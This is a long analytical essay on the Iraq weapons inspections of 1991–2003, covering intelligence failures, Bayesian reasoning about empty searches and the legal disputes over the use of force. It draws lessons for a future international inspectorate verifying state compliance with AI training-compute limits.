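Governments gave UNMOVIC about 100 tips on where to look, and it had time to check about 30. The Iraq Inquiry notes that British tips covered 19 sites, of which UNMOVIC visited seven and partly examined two more. In *Hans Blix*, an interview with the American television programme Frontline, Blix said that by January 2003 the tips had led to some conventional ammunition, illegally imported rocket parts and a stash of nuclear documents. He began to wonder how good the remaining intelligence could be if these tips were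 the best.

The most serious violation that UNMOVIC confirmed was the Al Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq had itself declared. The missile had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests, 22 per cent over the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq argued that it was legal, but outside experts unanimously concluded that both versions could exceed the limit. Blix set a deadline of 1 March for Iraq to start destroying the missiles, and Iraq met it. Arms Control Today puts the final number destroyed at 72. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, counted as destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles that Iraq had deployed, so the larger figure may include missiles not in service. Half the warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left.

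An AI inspectorate would face similar disputes over small violations. If the limit were 10^25 operations, a developer might finish a run at 1.2 × 10^25 and blame an accounting error. A technical panel could determine the correct figure, as one did for the missiles, and the Council could then demand a specific remedy by a fixed date.

### The reports to the Council

Blix's report on 27 January was harsh. He praised Iraq for opening its sites but said it had to do more on "substance", according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance,' Blix tells Security Council* (2003). Iraq's 12,000-page declaration of 7 December had settled none of the main open questions. Blix later said he had meant his tone partly as a warning to Iraq. Also on 27 January, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and asked for a few more months.

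By 14 February Iraq had supplied the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons. Blix questioned part of the case Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had made to the Council nine days earlier. Powell had shown satellite images of trucks at a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was cleaning up before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two images were taken several weeks apart and the movement could have been routine.

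The last of these reports came on 7 March, at the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). Blix said that Iraq had become much more active since late January, but that this was not the immediate cooperation the Council had demanded. He estimated the key remaining tasks would take months, "not years, nor weeks". ElBaradei had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme, and expected to give the Council a thorough assessment soon.

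Blix and ElBaradei were answering different questions. ElBaradei's IAEA had largely established the history of Iraq's nuclear program by 1998, so it only had to find out whether any work had restarted. Blix's UNMOVIC had inherited a long list of missing weapons, and three months of inspecting empty sites did not account for any of them. An AI inspectorate would therefore benefit from establishing what it can about a state's past training runs early, while the records still exist.

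### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Western intelligence services intercepted a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes bound for Iraq. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, which had far more experience with centrifuges, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. Most American agencies sided with the CIA in a joint estimate in October 2002.

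The CIA argued that the aluminum tubes were for centrifuges partly because Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than an ordinary rocket seemed to need. The IAEA brought in centrifuge experts and examined Iraqi designs, purchase records and committee minutes. It learned that Iraqi engineers had taken their original measurements from a few imported rockets before 1987. The copies worked badly, and several committees reviewed the project over the years, changing the specifications each time. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that it was highly unlikely Iraq could have adapted them for that use.

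The Iraq Survey Group later agreed that the tubes were for rockets. A puzzling detail had a bureaucratic explanation that outsiders could not have guessed from the tubes alone. A similar puzzle could easily arise if a company bought much faster network equipment than its declared work required. Inspectors should read the internal emails about the purchase before anyone treats it as evidence of a secret training run.

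### The uranium from Niger

President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. Several governments gave the IAEA documents that described an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The IAEA compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and recognised them as forgeries in about a day.

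Britain maintained that it had other intelligence, and that it had not seen the forged documents when it made its assessment. An Iraqi official had visited Niger in February 1999, and the IAEA acknowledged that the forgeries did not rule out an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium. But the purchase would have made little sense, because raw uranium is many steps from a bomb. Iraq also had some already, which the IAEA kept under seal and had found intact in December. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

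Discovering that a document is forged removes support for a claim but does not prove the claim false. Still, governments should have trusted their intelligence less after a mistake that took a day to find. AI could make forgery easier because anyone could use it to generate a convincing training log. Inspectors would therefore have to check logs against outside records such as power bills.

### The mobile laboratories

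The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence passed on his reports but did not let American officers question him. Powell showed the Council drawings of the trucks and said four sources supported the claim.

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons agents in trucks was particularly hard to test, because inspectors who found an empty building could not rule out that a truck had just left it. UNMOVIC inspected several declared and undeclared sites for the trucks and found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but nothing forbidden. Blix wanted to add random checks of road traffic, which would have required more staff.

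After the invasion, American forces captured two trailers that the CIA described as biological weapons plants. Blix noted in June 2003 that they did not match the mobile systems Iraq had told UNMOVIC about. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen for weather balloons, and it found no mobile weapons laboratories. Curveball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had such laboratories, admitted in 2011 that he had invented it.

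A report of a secret training run that moves between rented data centers would be just as hard to test, unless the source could name the cloud companies and the rental dates.

### The missing chemical weapons

The claim about missing chemical weapons was better founded than the others because it came from Iraq's own records. In November 2002 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the air force document that an official had taken from an UNSCOM inspector in 1998. It implied that Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. UNMOVIC estimated that those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. American agencies had separately estimated that Iraq probably had a stock of 100 to 500 tonnes.

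On 14 February 2003, Blix told the Council not to assume that 1,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for chemical agent existed, but said he could not exclude the possibility. UNMOVIC found only remnants of the chemical weapons programme, such as empty warheads. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production.

Some chemical munitions did remain in Iraq. By 2011 American troops had found about 5,000, all made before 1991. Most were in poor condition, but some were still dangerous enough to injure soldiers. Part of the gap in the accounts was probably real weapons that Iraq had lost track of, rather than an arsenal it was hiding for use.

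### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

The Iraq Survey Group had more than 1,000 people and could go anywhere without Iraqi minders. David Kay, who had led the team in the Baghdad parking lot in 1991, was its first head. He resigned in January 2004 and told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong". Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy chairman, took over and published the main report that autumn.

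The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart the programme had since decayed. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and after losing Al-Hakam in 1996 it apparently gave up hope of making new ones soon. The missile programme was the main exception, as Iraq was designing missiles with ranges far beyond the permitted limit. Kelley writes that the group confirmed nearly all of the IAEA's findings.

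The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to make banned weapons again once sanctions ended. It found no written plan for this and relied largely on interviews with captured officials. The conclusion is plausible given his history, but an intention to rebuild an arsenal later is much weaker grounds for urgent action than an existing arsenal.

Experts still disagree about why Iraq acted as though it had something to hide. Blix suggested in the Frontline interview that Saddam might have wanted his neighbours to fear weapons he no longer had. He also thought Saddam might have been too proud to submit, seen no reward for cooperating, or wanted to keep his conventional weapons from being bombed. Kelley rejects the idea of deliberate ambiguity, because Iraqi officials made it very clear that nuclear work had stopped and offered every help in proving it. Kelley's objection is strong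 for the nuclear inspections of 2002 and 2003, but it explains less about Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM in the 1990s.

### How "unaccounted for" became "hidden"

DW reports that Blix warned the Council against equating "unaccounted for" with "existing", and felt that the Americans paid no attention. The burden of proof lay with Iraq, so the Council could keep sanctions in place if Iraq failed to produce evidence. But the Council still would not know whether Iraq had any weapons, or where they were.

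Four official inquiries later examined why intelligence agencies had made this mistake. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the main judgements in the American estimate of October 2002. It blamed "group think" (PBS (2004)), meaning that analysts had assumed from the start that Iraq had weapons and read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. They had also based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainty. If each of three judgements has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the ones before it are right, the chance that all three are right is about 51 per cent.

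A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded in 2005 that American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. In one of its examples, Curveball had said that the mobile laboratories came and went from a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall that would have blocked them. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them, an explanation that meant no photograph of the building could have counted against Curveball.

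In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review put more emphasis on the sources. Britain had few agents in Iraq, and checks after the war cast doubt on a high proportion of them, according to the excerpts in Fox News' *Raw Data*. Butler thought the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified, The Independent reports. The government's September 2002 dossier also omitted the agencies' warnings about the evidence.

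Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that intelligence chiefs had never considered that Iraq might no longer have the weapons (The Christian Science Monitor, *Iraq war plan 'wholly inadequate,' UK report finds after 7-year inquiry*). It also found that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Prime Minister Tony Blair that continued production was "not established beyond doubt" (quoted in Thornton, Institute for Government).

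The inquiries explain the errors well, but Blix's point about incentives may best explain why most of them overstated Iraq's weapons programmes. Intelligence agencies had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and been blamed for it. They could expect much more blame for missing another weapon than for warning about one that did not exist. Agencies watching for secret AI projects would have the same incentive, especially if they had already missed one.

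### Why empty sites changed few minds

In January 2003 Blix told reporters that his teams had found no "smoking guns". A White House spokesman replied that "the problem with guns that are hidden is you can't see their smoke" (Dawn). The spokesman was partly right, because finding nothing is weak evidence that there are no weapons if the search would probably have missed them.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief after new evidence, shows how weak. Let *p* be the belief that hidden weapons exist before the search, and *m* the chance that the search would miss them if they did. If there are no weapons, the search always finds nothing. After an empty search, the belief should be:

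(*p* × *m*) / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and a search finds nothing. If the search would miss hidden weapons 40 per cent of the time, the official should still be 78 per cent sure they exist (0.36 / 0.46). If it would miss them only 10 per cent of the time, the official should be 47 per cent sure (0.09 / 0.19). The table adds other starting beliefs and a much worse search.

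| Belief before the search | Search misses 10% of the time | Misses 40% | Misses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 29% | 47% |
| 90% | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 99% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

A reasonable official could have stayed fairly confident after one empty search. But if four independent searches, each with a 40 per cent chance of missing hidden weapons, all found nothing, confidence that began at 90 per cent should fall to 19 per cent. The searches in Iraq were not fully independent, because one good hiding place might have defeated all of them.

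The failure to find weapons at sites the intelligence agencies had listed was stronger evidence. If an agency knows which building holds the weapons, an inspector who goes there should have a good chance of finding them. Dawn quotes Blix as saying it was puzzling to have "100 percent certainty" about the weapons and none about where they were. The failed tips should have made governments doubt the sources behind them, and those same sources supported the general claim that Iraq had weapons.

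Blix changed his view about as much as the evidence justified. He told Blair on 20 February that he still thought Iraq had forbidden items, but that his faith in the intelligence had weakened. Officials who were nearly certain at the start, or who thought Iraq could hide anything from anyone, had almost no reason to change their views. An AI inspectorate should therefore ask accusing governments, before each search, how likely it is to find something if the accusation is true. They would find it harder to claim afterwards that the search was never likely to find anything.

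### Whether inspections needed more time

Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, argued on 7 March that the inspections were working because Iraq was destroying missiles by a deadline and the nuclear questions were nearly settled. France, Russia and Germany had proposed giving Iraq a deadline for each remaining problem, and Fischer saw no reason to abandon inspections. Blix later said that Iraq would not have restarted chemical or biological programmes while inspectors were present. He put the cost of inspections at about $80 million a year, while the Iraq Survey Group wanted $600 million for another six months.

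The opposing argument was that Iraq cooperated only because an army was at its border. Blix and ElBaradei both acknowledged that outside pressure had probably helped. The United States could not keep some 250,000 troops there indefinitely, and Iraq had broken its promises before when the danger passed. The inspectors had also done little to resolve the question of the missing weapons, as Aita (2003) stressed in *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*.

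The inspections needed pressure behind them, but that did not make the inspectors' findings wrong. The inspectors had already discredited the claims about the aluminum tubes and the Niger documents. A few more months of inspections would probably have settled the nuclear question, but probably not the chemical and biological ones, because Iraq had too few records of what it had destroyed. Blix doubted that more inspections would have easily convinced the Americans. The Council would eventually have had to decide whether long-term monitoring was enough while some weapons were still unaccounted for.

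The pressure behind an AI inspection mandate would have to last as long as the inspections. A ban on chip deliveries could maintain that pressure at much lower cost than an army, though it would frighten a government less.

### Who should judge an accusation about AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how the IAEA judges states and what could be adapted for AI. In a process called state evaluation, the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors observe and with other material, such as news, trade data and tips from governments. An error or lie in one source may then show up as a conflict with the others. If an intelligence agency reported that a state under a Council mandate was secretly training a forbidden AI model, inspectors could check the claim in the same way.

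For AI, the three kinds of information might be a state's list of chips, the inspectors' counts and power readings, and satellite images or job advertisements. Krawec rates a public database of AI news, papers and shipping data as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rates compulsory hardware inventories as much less feasible, because no international body can demand them. A Council mandate would remove that obstacle in the inspected state. The IAEA reaches its conclusions roughly once a year, but a large training run can finish in a month, so an AI inspectorate would have to compare its information weekly or even daily.

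The inspectorate should judge how strong the evidence is, and the Council should decide what to do about it. Blix kept to this division in Iraq. He told the Council that inspectors could rely only on evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. An agency that accuses a state should therefore hand over the underlying documents as well as its conclusions, which happened too late with the Niger papers. Some AI evidence would be too sensitive to publish, so experts from several countries might have to examine it in private.

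Blix also wanted evidence to be challenged, much as a witness or a doctoral candidate is cross-examined. An AI inspectorate could assign a few of its analysts to argue that the accused state is innocent. They would look for an ordinary explanation of each suspicious purchase or power reading, and the director would send their case to the Council with the main report. This would at least prevent the mistake Chilcot found in Britain, where nobody had seriously considered that Iraq might have no weapons.

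### How much doubt to accept

No technical expert can tell the Council how much doubt is acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the example of the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

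Neither three nor seven inspections a year could have provided certainty. If there had been 50 unidentified tremors a year, three inspections would have covered 6 per cent of them and seven would have covered 14 per cent. Inspectors could have improved their chances by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but a government that wanted to reject the treaty could still have objected that the rest were not inspected.

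Daley expects similar arguments over limits on AI training. Some objections will expose real weaknesses, while others will come from people who oppose any agreement and treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. More intrusive inspections may reduce doubt, but they also expose more secrets, which makes the inspected state want to restrict access again. Daley proposes testing ways of cheating beforehand, under agreed assumptions and with independent replication, so that nobody can invent a new technical objection each time an agreement is close.

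The acceptable level of doubt should also depend on what the Council plans to do. If *C* is the harm of acting against an innocent state and *L* is the harm of failing to act against a guilty one, acting makes sense when the probability of guilt is above *C* / (*C* + *L*). An extra inspection does little harm to an innocent state. If missing a violation would be 19 times as harmful, any probability above 5 per cent is enough to justify the inspection. If wrongly shutting down a data center that also serves hospitals would be four times as harmful as missing the violation, the Council should require a probability above 80 per cent. Members would dispute the real values, but they would at least have to explain why they wanted the same standard of evidence for an inspection as for a shutdown.

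### What would clear a state

Inspectors can clear a state of a large training run more easily than of a small one. Suppose the Council thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has a secret data center with 100,000 chips. If a search would miss a site of that size only 5 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower the chance to about 5 per cent. If the Council gave the same 50 per cent chance to a site with 1,000 chips, which the search would miss 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower it only to 44 per cent. The accuser therefore has to state the size and dates of the alleged run, or the accused state will not know what it has to disprove.

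For known data centers, verified job records could clear the state if they left too few unexplained chip-hours for the alleged run. The inspectorate should agree on that threshold before it sees the records. It should also try to finish before the run ends because, as Daley notes, a regime that detects a run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

An accusation that a state already has a dangerous model is much harder to answer. Inspectors can test the models a state gives them, but a search for another copy on a portable drive would nearly always miss it, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that no copy exists. The Council could instead ask whether the state has enough unmonitored chips to use the model on a large scale, which inspectors can at least investigate.

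The IAEA's treatment of Iraq's nuclear programme offers a more realistic standard. By December 1998 the agency had no unresolved disarmament issues, although it still had questions about the past. It had designed its monitoring to allow for what it did not know, so an error about details would not necessarily undermine its conclusions about the programme. Kelley notes that the agency formally concluded in 2012 that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, and that two years later some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul. No sensible observer took them as evidence of a secret bomb programme. An AI inspectorate that had cleared a state should be able to treat a few forgotten servers in the same way, provided the state lets inspectors examine them.

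## The use of force after a finding of breach

When a government accused Iraq of a violation, it was also making a possible case for war. The Council had authorised the 1991 war, and the United States and Britain maintained for the next twelve years that a serious enough violation would revive that authorisation. They used this "revival argument" to justify air strikes in 1993 and 1998 and the invasion in 2003.

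### How an old authorisation could revive

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation. In resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council gave the states helping Kuwait authority to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out and to restore peace and security in the area.

The revival argument depends on how resolution 687 affected the authority to use force under resolution 678. In the first paragraph of 687, the UN Security Council affirmed its earlier resolutions on Iraq, including 678, except where 687 expressly changed them. It then declared a ceasefire on condition that Iraq accepted the disarmament terms. On this reading, the ceasefire suspended that authority without cancelling it, so the coalition could fight again without a new resolution if Iraq committed a material breach, a violation serious enough to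 destroy the basis of the ceasefire.

Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, rejected this in a letter of November 2002 that the Congressional Research Service reprints. He argued that the authorisation had lapsed when Iraq left Kuwait. In the last paragraph of resolution 687, the Council had also reserved to itself any "further steps" needed to carry out the resolution. Sabri's argument has some support in the drafting history. In resolution 686, the Council had said expressly that the authority to use force remained valid while Iraq met a first set of demands, but it did not repeat this in resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms a month later.

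A party to a ceasefire can normally resume fighting if its enemy seriously violates the terms. But the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire with Iraq, so it was unclear whether individual members of the coalition could decide that Iraq had broken them. Britain held that only the Council could decide this. The UN's chief lawyer, Carl-August Fleischhauer, had taken the same view in August 1992. The United States held that a breach was an objective fact, which any member state could assess for itself. The British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, knew of no other government that agreed with the Americans.

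### The raids of January 1993

The argument was strongest during the dispute over UNSCOM's flights in January 1993. The Council warned Iraq twice of "serious consequences" and both times declared it in material breach. On 13 January more than 100 American, British and French aircraft attacked air defences in southern Iraq. Four days later, American cruise missiles hit Zaafaraniyah, an industrial complex near Baghdad that had made equipment for the nuclear programme.

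Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said the first raid had a mandate under resolution 678. France took part in that raid but criticised the later cruise missile attack for exceeding what the Council had authorised. The Council had found a breach without saying how much force the finding allowed, and within a week two members of the coalition disagreed about how much was allowed.

### "Severest consequences" and the strikes of 1998

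In resolution 1154 of March 1998, the Council threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" if it violated the new agreement on access. President Clinton said this gave the United States authority to act. Russia, China and France thought the United States would first need another Council decision. The resolution's wording gives their view some support, because the Council also resolved to remain "actively seized" of the matter to ensure that Iraq complied.

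After Iraq stopped cooperating that autumn, the Council condemned it in resolution 1205 for a "flagrant violation", but did not call this a material breach. Iraq then promised to cooperate again. Butler reported that it had not done so, and the bombing began while Council members were meeting to discuss his report.

Over four nights the United States and Britain fired several hundred cruise missiles and attacked about 100 targets. Only a minority of the targets were plants linked to forbidden weapons, and many others belonged to the air defences, the security services and the Republican Guard. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London, and France soon stopped helping to patrol the no-fly zone over southern Iraq.

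The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* says Britain relied mainly on resolution 1205. Goldsmith later wrote that government lawyers had considered the legality of the strikes "no more than reasonably arguable". Even that may overstate the legal case, because the Council had chosen a weaker phrase than in 1993 and Iraq had then promised what the Council demanded. The United States and Britain decided for themselves that Iraq had broken the promise and that bombing was the right response.

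### The final opportunity

The Council returned to the stronger phrase in resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. In paragraph 1 it decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach". That finding alone might have revived the authority to use force immediately, but in paragraph 2 the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach, which inspectors would report to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet under paragraph 12 "to consider the situation". In paragraph 13 the Council recalled its warnings of "serious consequences".

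The members left open what would happen if they met and could not agree. In the American and British reading, the Council had already decided that any further failure would be a material breach, so it only had to hold a discussion. France and Russia had wanted the text to say that the Council would "decide" what to do, but settled for "consider". The opposing reading relied on the word "assessment", since the Council would have little reason to assess a breach if its assessment could change nothing. The final text also left out a clause from an early American and British draft that authorised members to use "all necessary means" after a further breach.

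China, France and Russia stated on the day of the vote that the resolution excluded "any automaticity in the use of force", and that it would be up to the Council to take a position if inspectors reported a failure to comply. Mexico and Ireland said that force would need a further decision. The United States said the resolution did not prevent any state from enforcing the Council's demands. All six voted for the resolution, probably because each could still claim that it had conceded nothing.

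In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution. Under their draft, Iraq would have missed its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. The United States and Britain were preparing to invade, and either could have vetoed that conclusion and so ensured that Iraq failed. By 12 March, Tony Blair and his foreign secretary saw no chance of a majority, and the sponsors never put the draft to a vote.

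### The Attorney General's advice

Goldsmith told Blair in mid-January that force would need another resolution. He softened his view after speaking to British and American officials who had negotiated resolution 1441. His secret advice of 7 March 2003, which The Guardian later published as *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005), addressed whether Britain could go to war without another resolution.

Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, concluded that a second resolution was the "safest legal course". He thought there was a "reasonable case" for acting without one, but warned that a court might well disagree. That case relied heavily on American assurances about what France had privately accepted, and Britain had little evidence of its own beyond a couple of telegrams. He also rejected the idea that Britain could ignore a veto it considered unreasonable. He advised that force had to be a proportionate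 way of disarming Iraq and that regime change could not be its objective.

The reasonable case also needed "hard evidence" that Iraq had not complied. Goldsmith wrote that the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be "highly significant", and that Blair should look very carefully at UNMOVIC's latest reports.

The head of the armed forces and a senior government lawyer wanted a plain answer on whether war would be lawful. On 13 March Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that it would be. The next day his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq was in further material breach, and on 15 March Blair's office replied that this was his "unequivocal view". Neither letter mentioned what the inspectors thought. On 17 March Goldsmith told Parliament that the authority to use force came from the combined effect of resolutions 678, 687 and 1441, as The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his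 advice on legality of action against Iraq* reports.

Britain had always maintained that the Council judged whether Iraq was in breach. On 6 March, Blair told his Cabinet that it was for the Council to determine whether Iraq was cooperating fully. On 15 March, he made that judgement himself. The Iraq Inquiry could not establish what specific grounds he relied on, and found that he had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence. The Cabinet never saw the advice of 7 March, which set out arguments on both sides.

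### Two inquiries on the legality of the war

In his public statement on the Iraq Inquiry's findings, Sir John Chilcot gave no view on whether the war was legal, saying that only a recognised court could settle the question. He called the way the government had reached its legal position "far from satisfactory". Britain had claimed to be upholding the Council's authority, but Chilcot concluded that it had undermined that authority by acting without majority support.

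A Dutch commission went further in January 2010. Led by Willibrord Davids, a retired Supreme Court judge, it investigated the Netherlands' decision to give the invasion political support. According to DW's *Dutch Iraq inquiry* (2010), the commission found that nobody could reasonably interpret resolution 1441 as authorising individual states to use force. Statewatch's *Dutch Iraq inquiry a slap on the wrist for the government* quotes the commission's main conclusion, that the war "had no sound mandate under international law".

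The Dutch conclusion is more convincing than the British government's. Goldsmith himself conceded that if no second decision was needed, states could use force even when an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it. It is hard to believe that China, France and Russia voted for that when they said the opposite the same day. Still, the Americans had been open about their own reading, and the other members adopted a text that did not rule it out. Any Council mandate for inspecting AI facilities should specify who decides that a state is in breach and what happens if the members cannot agree.

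### What force did to the inspections

Iraq had a clear way to avoid the force threatened against it, which was to let UNSCOM's aircraft land in January 1993 and to open the presidential sites in February 1998. In resolution 1194, the Council later noted "some tangible progress" in the months after Iraq opened the sites.

The strikes of December 1998 offered no such way out. The United States and Britain stopped after four days without getting any concession from Iraq. By then Iraq had already been bombed, and letting the inspectors back would not have ended the sanctions, so it kept them out for almost four years. Foreign governments lost their best source of information about Iraq's factories, which made it easier to believe in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons.

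Something similar has happened in Iran. Global Issues reports that in July 2026 Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, warned the Council of a "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's nuclear programme since the United States and Israel began attacking the country in late February. Without that continuity, inspectors cannot show that the material they last measured is still where they left it, and a later visit may not settle the question.

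An attack on a data center would leave a similar gap. Suppose a site had 100,000 H100s, and inspectors could identify only 90,000 in the wreckage. The other 10,000 might have been destroyed, or someone might have removed them the night before the attack. If they still worked, they would be enough for a large training run.

### The draft agreement's answer

The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed provisions for dealing with AI violations. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement with the help of a technical body. If the technical body could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the chips would have to be powered off, even without proof of a violation, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

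Other suspicions would go through a complaints procedure. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The executive council could order a challenge inspection with access within 24 hours, but only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

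These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take them against any state, including one outside the treaty, on "credible evidence" that the state was developing superintelligence or was about to. They would have to be proportionate and normally a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to change the regime or keep territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The executive council would review each action only afterwards.

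This is close to the American position on Iraq, because the state that wants to attack decides whether the evidence is good enough. Scher and colleagues add safeguards that the coalition in Iraq lacked, particularly the published conditions for stopping. But a review after an attack cannot undo it, and the executive council would have trouble condemning either of its two founding members. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 strikes as a precedent, which is awkward for a treaty that depends on inspection because those strikes ended the inspections.

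Their best argument is speed. At the rate used in earlier examples, 100,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, before the accused government even had to acknowledge a complaint. A strike would also be too late if someone had already copied the weights to another country. Force could therefore help only during a long run at a known site, and cutting the electricity might stop that run with fewer deaths.

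### Automatic measures, a Council vote or action by one state

Automatic measures suit violations that inspectors can establish with little judgement, such as a locked gate, a missing log or a chip that does not respond. The mandate could require the operator to switch off the affected chips within an hour and let it restart them once inspectors had what they needed. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, mistakenly shutting down 100,000 of them for a day would cost about $4.8 million in lost rental income. The Council could compensate the owner from a fund, and a small group of chips could keep running for hospitals and other essential services.

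A government that was defying the inspectors would probably ignore the order. The draft therefore also allows for equipment that could disable chips remotely. This would penalize refusal without an attack, but whoever controlled the equipment could threaten a country's banks and power grid, and a hacker might find a way to use it too. Few governments would install it unless several rival states had to agree before it could be used.

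Measures that are hard to reverse, such as destroying the chips, should need a new Council vote. That vote could be delayed or vetoed, which is a risk if a dangerous model is weeks from completion. The automatic shutdown would reduce that risk by keeping the chips off while the Council examined the evidence. If the state refused to switch them off, members would at least be voting on a refusal that inspectors had witnessed.

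The Council could state in the mandate that an inspector's report does not authorise anyone to use force, although no mandate can stop a powerful state from acting alone if it thinks its survival is at stake. The United States would probably not have accepted such a statement in 2002 and might veto one now. If it did, the other members would know before the inspections began how it intended to use the findings. None of this would help much against the United States or China, since bombing a data center in either country could start a war between nuclear powers.

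### How the threat of attack changes an inspection

If there is no penalty, a government can turn inspectors away, as Iraq did repeatedly once the Council was too divided to respond. The threat of an attack creates other problems, some of which affect even a government that has followed the rules.

An enemy can use an accurate declaration to choose targets. Iraq refused to give Butler a map of the presidential sites for this reason, and the targets bombed in December 1998 did include palaces and security headquarters. A register of data centers with their addresses, power lines and cooling systems would be just as useful to an air force. A government that feared an attack might leave sites off the register, put them underground or build them next to hospitals, and each of these precautions would look like evidence of guilt. The inspectorate could keep the exact layouts confidential, but satellites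 would still show where the large sites were.

The threat of force can also make it dangerous for a state to be honest. Under resolution 1441, an omission from Iraq's declaration could count towards a new material breach. Iraq had no stockpiles left to declare, so a truthful answer looked like an omission to governments that were sure the weapons existed. Iraq did admit to having the Al Samoud 2 missile, and its opponents then cited the missile as evidence against it. A state that discovers one of its companies has started an illegal training run will hesitate to report it if the report could be used to justify an air strike. The mandate should guarantee that a state which itself reports a violation and stops it will face nothing worse than closer monitoring.

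Governments that want to attack have a reason to influence what the inspectors write. Russia and others accused Butler of shaping his December 1998 report to suit Washington, which he denied. Butler acknowledged in it that Iraq had cooperated with most of the monitoring inspections, but nobody had settled beforehand how many refusals would count as a failure to cooperate. Governments that oppose any penalty will instead press inspectors to call a refusal a misunderstanding.

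Inspectors could protect themselves by reporting facts under headings the Council fixed in advance: how long they waited at the gate, how many chips were missing and how many hours of logs they could not explain. They should publish the same figures for every state they inspect and let the Council decide whether there was a breach. Governments would still argue over what the figures meant, but they would have less to gain from pressing the chief inspector to change the wording of a report.
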